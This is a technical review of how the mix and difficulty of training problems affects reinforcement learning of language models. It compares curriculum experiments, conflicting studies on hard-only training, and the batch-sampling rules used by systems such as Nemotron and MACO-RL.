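In Progress Rewards, a different model, the prover, writes the completions. Prakash and Buvanesh used provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard problems, and at least half the steps received a non-zero score. The learner still failed, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers' behaviour was too different from the learner's for the scores to be useful.

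Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains a model to get at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage it to try different approaches. The method does not compare attempts with their group's average, so when every attempt fails, it makes all of them less likely without making any better attempt more likely. This is a more likely cause of its failure than the one Prakash and Buvanesh give, which is that penalties for wrong attempts become very large when the failure rate *p* is close to 1. Their formula for N = 8 sets this penalty at 8(1 − p⁷)/(1 − p⁸), which stays between 7 and 8 at any failure rate.

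### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, using equal shares of each kind of graph:

| Training graphs | Result on 10×10 graphs |
|---|---|
| 10×10 only | No success |
| 10×10 and 5×5 | About 85% solved |
| 10×10 and 2×5 (two branches, five points per path) | No useful improvement |
| 10×10 and 5×2 (five branches, two points per path) | No useful improvement |
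| All four kinds | Learned the task |

When the easier problems were 2×5 or 5×2 graphs, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, the reward for solving the easy half of the set and none of the hard half. The model's written reasoning suggests why. After training with 2×5 graphs, it often explored only two branches before answering. On a 5×2 graph, the destination is directly connected to the centre, so the answer is just the two numbers in the question and the model doesn't need to search. Only the 5×5 graphs required the model to both follow a path over several points and check several branches.

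A model trained only on 5×5 graphs solved about 65% of 10×10 graphs. Adding 10×10 graphs to the training set raised that share to about 85%, so the easier problems alone could produce most of the improvement.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty level, because a developer usually can't tell in advance which one will help. Their result only partly supports this. The full mixture included the 5×5 graphs, which already worked, so the result shows that the model could still learn from them when half the training set was unhelpful easy graphs. It does not show that a broad mixture will always contain a helpful level. A mixture of 2×5, 5×2 and 10×10 graphs would have tested whether the model can combine skills it learns separately.

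### How success spreads to harder problems

Training on easier problems can make harder ones learnable. Suppose the learner has found the right branch and follows each connection correctly half the time. A path of five points has four connections, so the learner succeeds on 6% of attempts, and 28% of groups of five attempts contain at least one success. A path of ten points has nine connections, so the learner succeeds on 0.2% of attempts, and 1% of groups contain a success. If training on the shorter paths raises its reliability to 90% per connection, it will succeed on 39% of attempts at the longer ones and can then learn from the rewards it earns on them.

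*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process mathematically for a simplified model that can already carry out each step and only has to learn to chain steps together. Training only on problems beyond a certain chain length gives an exponentially small training signal. With a mixture of lengths, the model learns the shortest problems first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if each length in the mixture is only a modest multiple of the one before. If the gaps are large, the model makes no visible progress for long periods and then improves suddenly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit lengths. A fixed mixture can therefore produce an easy-to-hard order of learning without a curriculum.

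*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified model that follows a chain of points to its end. With enough short problems in the training data, learning time grows at most with the square of the chain's length. If every problem requires a number of steps proportional to that length, the model barely changes until training has run exponentially long.

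They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15. It scored 52.9% after training only on that complexity, and 96.2% after training on an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15. A mixture of complexities 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it contained no problems as hard as the test. Training only on very simple problems did not work. The 52.9% score means that the model earned some reward when it trained only on the hard problems, so easier problems can also help with a task that the model partly solves.

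### Equally difficult problems with different skills

The 5×5 graphs were both harder than the two unhelpful kinds and more similar to the target, so the star-graph experiment does not separate difficulty from skill. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating them. The learner, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote programs in an invented language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target programs had to accept tapes containing a given colour sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Before training, the model solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

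The model trained first on basic problems, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target problems. One intermediate family required matching patterns of colours, and the other required reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the numbers. The two families were about equally hard for a panel of four models, but the model learned to solve nearly all the target problems after training on pattern matching, while its success rate stayed low after training on number comparison.

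Sun and colleagues also reached the target without easier problems. They first rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed, then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%. Because a wrong program may still pass some of its tests, partial credit worked where VinePPO could not. On a harder family of problems, however, it never led to a fully correct program.

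Adding easier problems can also hinder learning on the hard ones. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve fewer of the mathematics problems it had never solved when easier problems were mixed in than when it trained on the hard problems alone.

### A grid of depth and complexity

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied two kinds of difficulty separately, using computer-generated stories about people and objects. For example, Alice might give her red ball to Bob, who then lends it to Carol, and the question would be who has the ball. Depth is the number of events that affect the object the question is about, so this story has a depth of two.

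Complexity measures how much else is happening in the story. At level 1, a story follows one object among five to eight people. At level 6, it follows five objects among 18 to 25 people, who handle several objects and often exchange them. The ten depths and six complexity levels form a grid of 60 cells.

They trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on the easiest part of the grid (depths 1 to 4 and complexities 1 and 2). They then trained it further with GRPO on 220,000 problems spread evenly over a chosen set of cells, and compared 15 such sets. The table shows the percent accuracy over the whole grid for four of these sets. Deductive questions ask about the state of an object, and abductive ones ask the model to infer something missing from the story. An answer counted only if the reasoning steps were also right.

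| Training set | Cells | Problems per cell | Deductive | Abductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-focused: all depths, complexity 1–2 | 20 | 11,000 | 45.2 | 20.2 |
| Complexity-focused: depth 1–4, all complexities | 24 | 9,167 | 45.3 | 22.7 |
| Joint: every cell in the two sets above | 36 | 6,111 | 55.9 | 23.5 |
| Everything except the easiest corner | 52 | 4,231 | 56.3 | 17.7 |

Training on the joint set raised deductive accuracy by more than ten points over training on either narrower set. Some of this gain comes from the test, which covers the whole grid and so favours training sets that cover more of it. But training on the joint set also gave better results on nearly every deductive cell, including cells where the narrower sets gave more practice. On abductive questions, its advantage was too small to be clear.

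Practice on harder problems did not preserve the model's ability to solve easier ones. When training left out the easiest corner, the share of abductive questions in that corner that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts fell 17.9 points below its level before GRPO.

### Easy-to-hard order on the grid

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether order matters when the cells and the total number of problems stay the same. For complexity, the easy-to-hard schedule trained on levels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. They used a similar schedule for depth and also ran both in reverse. The table shows how far overall accuracy fell below that of an even mixture:

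| Order, in three blocks | Complexity | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 3.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Hard to easy | 2.0 points | 4.3 points |

Dividing the easy-to-hard schedule into more blocks made it worse. Each block left out the problems from earlier blocks, and the model lost some of what it had learned as it adapted to the new ones. The easy-to-hard schedule ended with hard problems and favoured the harder cells, while the reverse schedule favoured the easier ones.

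Zhu and colleagues conclude that easy-to-hard training helps with hard problems because the model practised them most recently, not because it built on easier skills. The reversed schedule supports this, since the cells that benefited changed with the final block. They also point out that the even mixture did better overall without a separate easy phase, but this is weaker evidence because a mixture can also build skills gradually, as it did with the star graphs. Using repeats of earlier blocks for 20% of the training data mainly improved results on easier cells, which fits their view that forgetting was the problem.

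They trained each version only once, so differences of a few points may not recur in repeated runs. They also compared the schedules only on the 107-million-parameter model and with a fixed budget. A larger model, or more training in each block, might give a different result.

### Different skills behind the same success rate

The depth-focused model practised long chains of events and the complexity-focused model practised stories with many objects, yet their deductive accuracy was almost identical, at 45.2% and 45.3%. A learner can also have the same success rate on two kinds of training problem for different reasons. For example, it might solve 25% of long stories about one object and 25% of short stories about five, but lose track of the sequence in the long stories and follow the wrong object in the short ones. A filter based on success rate would treat both kinds of story the same,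 even though practice on one might do little to improve performance on the other.

When a program generates the problems, a developer can measure the success rate for each combination of settings and see which skill is missing. Ordinary collections of mathematics or programming problems have no such settings, so the developer would have to guess the relevant skills from the topic or from the learner's mistakes. The star graphs and the stories are artificial tasks, and the models that learned them were small. It is unclear how many separate skills a realistic task involves, or how often a broad mixture of problems would cover them all.

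## Why studies disagree about training on hard problems only

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, yet some researchers got their best results by training on the problems their models found hardest. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) reports the largest gains from training on the hardest tenth of a collection. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), by a team at ZTE, also reports the best results with hard problems, though by a small margin.

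Other results point the opposite way. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found that small models did as well or better without hard problems. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training only on hard problems did worse than training on all problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that models learn slowly from hard problems but keep more of their ability to solve a problem when given many attempts.

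All five studies trained language models with GRPO, but they used the word "hard" for different things:

| Study | Learner | Definition of hard | Sets compared | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues | Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama models, 4 to 14 billion parameters | Lowest success rates in 5 or 10 attempts, including zero | Hardest, middle, easiest and random tenths | Accuracy on school arithmetic and object tracking | Hardest tenth best |
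| *NebulaExp-8B* | Qwen3, 8 billion | Success rate above 0 and below 0.5 | Hard, easy, both, everything, easy then hard | Average of 11 tests | Hard 60.74, easy 59.44 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | Levels 4 and 5 of MATH, as people rated them | Levels 1–3, levels 1–5 | One attempt at MATH problems | Levels 1–3 better or equal |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion | No success in 8 attempts | Hard, medium, easy, everything | One attempt, five mathematics tests | Hard 1.07 to 11.24 points below everything |
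| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Low success rate, above zero, for a trained copy of the learner | Hard, easy, everything | At least one success in 128 attempts | Hard above everything |

### Two results in favour of hard problems

Pikus and colleagues asked which problems a developer should choose when the budget covers only a tenth of them. In the main experiment, the untrained model attempted each GSM8K problem five times. They then trained separate copies on different tenths of the collection, for 1,000 steps with one problem and eight attempts per step. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on the test:

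| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 40.3 points. For three of the four models, training on the hardest tenth of problems beat training on the easiest tenth by a wide margin, but it beat training on a random tenth by only 1.0 to 4.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding easy problems. Pikus and colleagues attribute this to how often the eight attempts included both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 34.1% of training steps on the hardest tenth and 3.7% on the easiest.

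Another comparison used 1,000 GSM8K problems, including 409 that Qwen3-4B solved less than a quarter of the time. Training on those 409 led to 84% accuracy, compared with 77% for all 1,000 and 68% for 409 easier ones. This is better evidence for hard-only training, because the full set contained the same hard problems. The evidence on harder tests is thin. With eight attempts at each question, the model trained on the hardest tenth solved six of 15 questions from AIME 2025, and the untrained model solved five.

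The starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it must have started at 60.6% or lower. Li, Chen and Lu's untrained learner scored 61% on the same test, despite being from an earlier Qwen generation and having about a tenth as many parameters. The larger model probably lost many points because its answers were cut off or in a format that the checker rejected. If so, the hardest tenth of the problems would include many of these failures, and training on them would correct the failures quickly. Hard problems would be less useful where the model fails because it can't do the mathematics.

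The method also saves less labeling than the budget suggests. To count a model's successes, a developer needs the right answers, even to the problems left out of training.

The ZTE team compared five sets, each drawn from mathematics, coding and instruction-following problems. The planned size was 10,000 problems:

| Success rates in the training set | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 0.5 (hard) | 60.74 |
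| Easy problems first, then hard | 60.41 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 60.24 |
| All problems | 59.89 |
| From 0.5 to below 1 (easy) | 59.44 |

The hard set led the easy one by 1.30 points, and 0.57 of those came from a single coding test. The coding result is hard to interpret because the team says it rated the difficulty of coding problems with only two attempts each, which allows success rates of 0, 0.5 and 1. Under its definitions, every coding problem with mixed results would count as easy and none as hard. Either the hard set contained no coding problems or the team rated them in some other way.

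The team started its main reinforcement learning run from a supervised model that averaged 60.99, higher than all five of these results. If the comparison started from the same model, all five sets lowered the average, and the comparison shows which lowered it least. Neither of the team's final models was trained on hard problems only. One was trained on problems with success rates above 0 and below 1, and the other on problems of medium difficulty.

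### Rarely solved and unsolved problems

*NebulaExp-8B* excludes problems with no successes from its hard set, whereas the hard set in the mechanistic study contains only such problems. That study trained three models on MATH. The table gives their average scores in percent on five mathematics tests:

| Learner | Untrained | All problems | "Medium" | Unsolved in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
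| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.91 | 37.63 | 38.08 | 31.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.13 | 46.68 | 47.64 | 35.45 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 21.30 | 20.81 | 21.29 | 19.74 |

The three models averaged 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points lower when trained only on unsolved problems than when trained on the full collection. Another table in the paper lists the smallest model's full-data average as 36.67, which would make its gap 4.8 points. Compared with no training, training on the unsolved problems changed the averages by +0.97, −0.68 and −1.56 points, so the two Qwen models learned little from them.

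The paper defines "medium" in two ways. The formula for this comparison includes every problem solved at least once in eight attempts, but an appendix excludes problems solved all eight times. If the formula is right, the medium set is the full collection minus the unsolved problems. That is the same as the "easy plus medium" set, which the paper elsewhere reports as the best. The medium set's lead of 0.5 to 1.0 points over the full collection would then come from dropping unsolved problems, not from concentrating on problems of intermediate difficulty.

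Even when the paper separates easy problems from medium ones, their starting success rates overlap. In one experiment, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time. The ten easy problems had starting success rates between 0.70 and 0.88, and the ten medium ones between 0.59 and 0.81. Average scores after training were almost equal, at 35.1% and 35.5%.

A further comparison varied how many failures a problem needed to count as hard. The table shows the change in average score from the untrained model, in points:

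| Hard set | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed one attempt | +3.08 | +5.86 |
| Failed two out of two | +2.34 | +3.05 |
| Failed four out of four | +1.71 | +1.55 |
| Failed eight out of eight | +0.97 | −0.68 |

A model that has failed a problem once may still often solve it. As the definition of "hard" gets stricter, such problems drop out and the gain from training shrinks. The training sets also get smaller, so a lack of variety may explain part of the decline. DeepSeek-Math shows no such pattern, but no training set raised its average score above that of the untrained model.

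These results suggest that a hard set is useful if the learner can solve enough of it during training. The number of failed attempts is only a rough guide to that. The table shows how often a problem with a given true success rate would look unsolved:

| True success rate | After 5 attempts | After 8 attempts | After 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 43% | almost never |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 0.1% |
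| 1% | 95% | 92% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 88% |

This helps explain how Pikus and colleagues could succeed with a set that included unsolved problems. Qwen3-4B solved 409 of the 1,000 problems at most once in five attempts. The hardest tenth were probably mostly problems it never solved in those attempts. Yet a third of the training steps on that tenth produced both right and wrong answers, so the model could sometimes solve many of them.

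### Lucky answers and wrong answer keys

The mechanistic study also gives a reason hard problems might do harm. When only one attempt at a problem is correct, GRPO gives that attempt a large advantage, which can strongly reinforce a guess or shortcut that happened to reach the right answer.

One example is a geometry problem about parallel lines and a 130° angle. In one attempt, the model wrote only the correct answer, 40, and the checker accepted it. Training the model on this problem alone shortened its average test answer from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell, so a developer could use answer length as an early warning.

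Repeating one problem exaggerates the damage, because other problems in an ordinary training set would reward proper reasoning. Not every hard problem had this effect, either. The researchers trained on ten hard problems separately, and the model never earned a reward on three of them. Of the other seven, two lowered the model's average score and five raised it.

The best of these runs, trained on a single problem, reached 39.8%, higher than any result from the easy or medium problems. However, that problem's first recorded success rate was 0.43, so it was not really hard. The run also beat training on the entire MATH collection, which averaged 37.6%. If one problem can beat the whole collection, a difference of a few points between two training sets is weak evidence about their difficulty.

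Wrong answer keys also make problems look hard. In one of the paper's examples, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the daily pills cost $1.50 each, and the other five cost $5.50 more each. The question asks for the total cost, which is $574, but the answer key gives the cost of one day, $41. A model that reasons correctly is marked wrong every time, and it can earn the reward only by making the same mistake as the key. The ZTE team's rule, which requires at least one success, would remove many such problems.

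The researchers tested whether unsolved problems could become useful by rewriting them so that the model received the original answer and had to recover one of the numbers in the question. After training on the rewritten problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9%, about the same as the full-data run in the same comparison. This suggests the subject matter was useful once the model could earn rewards on it. However, each problem could produce several rewritten versions, so the new set was also more varied. The scores listed for the original hard set in this comparison are identical to the untrained model's scores in another table, which may be a copying error.

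Yadav and colleagues used a reward that can reinforce wrong answers when every attempt at a problem fails. For a level 5 problem, a wrong answer scores −2.3 and an answer the program can't read scores −6. If three of four attempts give wrong answers and the fourth is unreadable, each wrong answer scores above the group's average. Leaving aside small bonuses and penalties for format and length, it gets an advantage of +0.58, so training makes it more likely. A simple reward of 1 or 0 would reinforce none of the attempts, because all four would score 0.

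### Problems that are hard for people

Yadav and colleagues used MATH's own difficulty levels, which people assigned. They trained each model on four subjects, using either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels, and made four attempts at each problem. They never trained on the hard levels alone. The table shows accuracy in percent on test problems from all levels:

| Model size | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
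|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| 3 billion | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on hard problems when it trained only on levels 1 to 3, scoring 29.0% instead of 24.9% on level 4 and 14.9% instead of 12.5% on level 5. Levels 1 to 3 make up about 45% of the collection, so training on them alone was shorter. To test whether shorter training explained the improvement, Yadav and colleagues also trained the model on a random 45% of the problems from all five levels. It did worse than with the full collection, which suggests that the improvement came from the choice of problems and not from the shorter training.

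The improvement was uneven across subjects. The level 4 figures are simple averages over algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Geometry rose from 12.0% to 23.2%, which accounts for two-thirds of the gain in the average, while number theory did not change. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points on level 4, but only because algebra rose by 12 points while the other three subjects fell. If hard problems generally interfered with learning, removing them should have helped more evenly. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because only one run was reported per setting.

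Yadav and colleagues conclude that models of this size lack the capacity to learn from hard problems. But problems that people assign to the same level can vary widely in difficulty for a model. After training on levels 1 to 3, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 30.6% of level 5 algebra problems and 4.5% of level 5 geometry problems. A rule that selected problems by the model's own success rate would keep many of the algebra problems and drop most of the geometry problems.

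Training on GSM8K also gave the two larger models better scores on MATH's numerical questions than training on MATH itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K, compared with 39.4% after training on MATH levels 1 to 3 and 39.0% after training on all MATH levels. The GSM8K run also used a different reward, a higher learning rate and two passes through the data instead of one, so the easier problems may not explain the higher scores.

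### One attempt and 128 attempts

A training set can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt and still reduce the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Take 100 test problems, half of them easier and half harder, with invented success rates:

| Model | Easier half | Harder half | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 86% |
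| After easy problems | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |
| After hard problems | 60% | 3% | 31.5% | 99% |

Training on easy problems looks far better than training on hard ones when the model gets one attempt at each test problem, and far worse when it gets 128. A user who wants one reliable answer would prefer the model trained on easy problems. The model trained on hard problems would be more useful to a developer who can generate many answers and check them automatically.

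Nguyen and colleagues measured success in 128 attempts. They first trained a copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all of MATH, had it attempt every problem 64 times, and discarded the problems it never solved. They sorted the rest by the trained copy's success rate and trained fresh copies on different parts. This method requires an extra training run, but the problems it discards probably include many with wrong answer keys.

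On the hard part, accuracy on the training problems barely rose. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts, after 512 training steps:

| Training set | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| All problems | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Easy problems | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Hard problems | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |

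Hard-only training beat the other two training sets on all three tests, but its scores differed only slightly from those of the untrained model. The average over the three tests was 72.5% after training on hard problems, 72.3% without training and 70.0% after training on all problems. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the hard set again did better than the full one, although the hard-trained model scored below the untrained one on two of the three tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran each setting only once. Their clearest result is that hard-only training reduced the model's range less than other training did.

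They also compared the models on just the test problems that the untrained model had never solved. The untrained model would solve some of these by luck in another 128 attempts, so a trained model's score above zero is little evidence that training helped. Comparing the trained models with each other is fairer. The model trained only on hard problems solved more and more of these problems as training went on, while the model trained on everything made much less progress.

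Despite that progress, the model forgot how to solve some problems when Nguyen and colleagues extended hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps. This lowered both its average accuracy on MATH-500 and its overall success in 128 attempts. They saw the same forgetting in a small network that classified handwritten digits. They first trained it on a set where some digits were much more common than others, then used reinforcement learning on mostly rare digits. The network's range of correct answers first widened, then shrank as it forgot the common digits.

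One proposed explanation is primacy bias, a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. Reinforcement learning makes only small changes to a model's internal representations. These are enough to improve skills the model already has, but learning hard problems takes larger changes, which can damage older skills.

### Which disagreements remain

Whether a study measures success in one attempt or many doesn't fully explain the conflict. Only Nguyen and colleagues base their main result on success in many attempts. The other four studies mostly measure accuracy per attempt, and their results still conflict.

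Differences in how the studies define "hard" explain more of the disagreement. The ZTE team trained on problems that the learner sometimes solved, and saw a small benefit. In the mechanistic study, hard-only training failed most clearly on problems that the learner had failed in all eight attempts. Yadav and colleagues' difficulty levels mix problems that a small model can sometimes solve with many that it almost never can, so the three results don't contradict one another.

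The conflict between Pikus and colleagues and the mechanistic study is harder to resolve. In Pikus and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B learned more from the 409 problems it rarely solved than from the full set of 1,000 that included them. In the mechanistic study, even the mildest hard set, made up of problems the model failed on a single attempt, left the two Qwen models 3.6 and 4.7 points behind the full collection. Both hard sets contained problems that the learner could solve. The results might differ because of the choice of collection, GSM8K or MATH, or because of answer-format failures in the GSM8K experiment. To find out, a researcher would need to repeat both selections on one collection with one learner and report how often the groups of attempts contained a success.

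Studies may also disagree because they train for different lengths of time. The full-data run in the mechanistic study lasted 58 steps, compared with 512 for Nguyen and colleagues. Models learn slowly from hard problems. In Sun, Cao and colleagues' robot-sorting task, for example, the model made almost no progress for hundreds of steps before it suddenly improved. A short run could therefore end before hard problems start to help, making them look useless.

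It is also unclear whether adding hard problems to a training set helps or harms performance on hard tests. Yadav and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse, whereas Chaudhry's 4-billion-parameter model did much better on hard counting problems after training on a set that included them. Chaudhry measured difficulty by the learner's own performance and rewarded only correct answers, while Yadav and colleagues used human difficulty ratings and a reward that can reinforce wrong answers. Repeating Yadav and colleagues' MATH experiment with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones would show whether the hard problems or the reward caused the harm.

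## How working systems choose the mixture during training

Developers of large models rarely train on only hard or only easy problems. They usually estimate the model's success rate on each problem and use a sampling rule to choose the next batch based on those estimates. The rules from 2025 and 2026 range from a filter applied once to schedules that adjust after every batch. Developers tested some of these rules against random sampling and adopted others from earlier systems.

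### Nemotron's moving target

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, tool use and many other kinds of task. The sampling rule comes from the report on a smaller model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which credits *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) with the original method.

In that original version, the learner was LN-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters. Before training, a smaller model called LN-Super attempted each problem eight times, and the developers dropped every problem it solved at least 75% of the time. For each batch, the algorithm set a Gaussian (bell-shaped) target distribution of success rates, whose centre moved from high to lower success rates during training. If too few problems remained at some success rate, the algorithm filled the gap with problems from the rates that had the most left.

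For Nano, the developers measured the learner's own success rates after supervised fine-tuning and dropped only the problems it always solved. The centre of the curve fell linearly over the training steps. When progress levelled off, they measured all the tasks again with the best model so far and built a new schedule.

A problem with success rate *p* gets the weight

exp(−(p − m)² / (2s²)),

where *m* is the centre of the curve and *s* its width. The table shows how this would fill a batch of 128 problems, the size used for Nano, if the width were 12.5 points and the centre moved from 75% to 25%. The width and both centres are invented, and all the problems come from one domain.

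| Success rate before training | Problems in an early batch | Problems in a late batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7 |
| 12.5% | 0 | 31 |
| 25% | 0 | 51 |
| 37.5% | 1 | 31 |
| 50% | 7 | 7 |
| 62.5% | 33 | 1 |
| 75% | 54 | 0 |
| 87.5% | 33 | 0 |

Suppose only 20 problems with a success rate of 75% were left when the algorithm built the early batch. The batch would be 34 problems short. If problems the model had never solved were the most plentiful, they would fill those places and make up a quarter of an "easy" batch.

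The late batch is easier for the learner than its success rates suggest, because those rates were measured before training. Under the Rasch model, if a learner's ability rises by one unit, its success rate on a problem it used to solve 25% of the time rises to 48%. Lowering the centre during training can therefore keep the learner's real success rate near the middle, if the developer guesses the speed of improvement about right.

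Nano's batches also give each domain, such as mathematics or coding, a fixed share, and each domain has its own curve. Otherwise, a late batch could come mostly from whichever domain had the most hard problems. Fixed shares work less well with many domains. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, each domain then supplies so few samples per batch that its training signal is diluted. NVIDIA therefore also trained more than ten specialist models and used on-policy distillation to combine their skills in Ultra.

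The four NVIDIA reports, including *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on a mid-sized model, differ in how much they tested:

| Report | Model that set the success rates | Problems dropped | Support for the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-Nemotron* | LN-Super, not the learner | Solved at least 75% of the time | Compared with training without a curriculum |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | The learner before reinforcement learning | Always solved | Compared with random sampling |
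| *Nemotron 3 Super* | The learner before reinforcement learning | Consistently solved | Adopted from Nano |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Not named | Not stated | Adopted from Nano |

The Nano comparison started from an intermediate version of the model and kept the domain shares the same. The developers report stable learning in several domains with the moving curve, while random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones. For LN-Ultra, they report steadier training and higher accuracy. Both reports show learning curves but don't give the size of the gain or how much repeated runs would vary. The comparisons also don't show that the centre has to move, since a fixed curve centred on 50% would avoid most of the very easy problems too.

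Using LN-Super to grade problems for LN-Ultra was reasonable at first. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, LN-Super scored 66.7% and LN-Ultra 66.4% after supervised fine-tuning. By the end of reinforcement learning, LN-Ultra scored 76.0%, so the success rates measured with LN-Super were probably lower than LN-Ultra's own by then.

### Thresholds and buffers

A simpler rule is to filter the problems once. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, removed the problems that the starting model already solved often. During training, it used DAPO's dynamic sampling to replace uninformative groups. The paper does not show the filter's effect, because its published test scores come from the model before reinforcement learning. In the ZTE team's comparison, dropping both the always-solved and the never-solved problems raised the average score by only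 0.35 points.

Removing easy problems does little when most problems are too hard. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. One kind of task was to add a feature to an existing program. A screening model tried each of these tasks eight times and failed every attempt on 82.66% of them. With random sampling, most attempts would go to tasks this hard and often give no training signal.

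Their method, Maco-RL, sorts such tasks into three buffers and draws a fixed share of each batch from each:

- The Frontier Buffer (20%) holds tasks that the model has never solved. The algorithm rests a task after repeated failures and tries it again later. After its first success, a task moves permanently to the Reinforcement Buffer.
- The Reinforcement Buffer (60%) holds tasks that the model has solved at least once, and favours those with a success rate near 25%.
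- The History Buffer (20%) holds tasks from earlier stages of training, drawn at random to limit forgetting.

Within the Reinforcement Buffer, the weight is again a Gaussian, centred at 0.25 with a width of 0.25. A task with a success rate of 25% in its latest group of attempts gets a weight of 1, compared with 0.61 at 50%, 0.14 at 75% and 0.01 at 100%. A task that the model once solved but has just failed eight times also gets 0.61, so the buffer still returns to some tasks that may teach the model nothing.

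Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary sampling on the feature tasks. The History Buffer was empty, so a quarter of the samples went to the 2,566 unsolved tasks and three-quarters to the 538 tasks with at least one success. On average, each of those 538 tasks came up about 14 times as often as each unsolved task.

After 25 training steps, the model trained with buffers passed 42.87% of the software tests, against 39.78% with ordinary sampling. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.21 to 8.51 percentage points, so there may be no real gain. The model trained with ordinary sampling solved more of the initially unsolved tasks (33, compared with 15), but it presumably tried such tasks over three times as often, so the model trained with buffers probably solved more of them per attempt. The tasks were screened with a faster model than the learner, so the learner may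 have been able to solve some of the "unsolved" tasks from the start.

A separate test of how to balance domains had a clearer result. Each batch held 32 tasks, either all from one domain, with the domains taking turns, or eight from each of four domains. When the domains took turns, the reward on office tasks fell to zero by step 25 and the model began to misuse its tools. Training with mixed batches stayed stable, which supports Nemotron's practice of including every domain in each batch. However, the collapse may depend on Maco-RL's asynchronous training, in which the model learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

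### Adjusting difficulty after each batch

A developer can change the difficulty of tasks directly when a program or a model writes them. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, used an 8-billion-parameter model to write tasks, play the user, imitate the tools and judge the result. One number, D, sets the difficulty on a scale such as 1 to 100. Raising D adds tools and turns of conversation, makes the user vaguer and the instructions less detailed, and makes the judge stricter.

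Each attempt earns −1, 0 or 1. After a batch with average reward *r*, the next difficulty is

- D + 3 if r > 0.5
- D − 3 if r < 0
- D otherwise.

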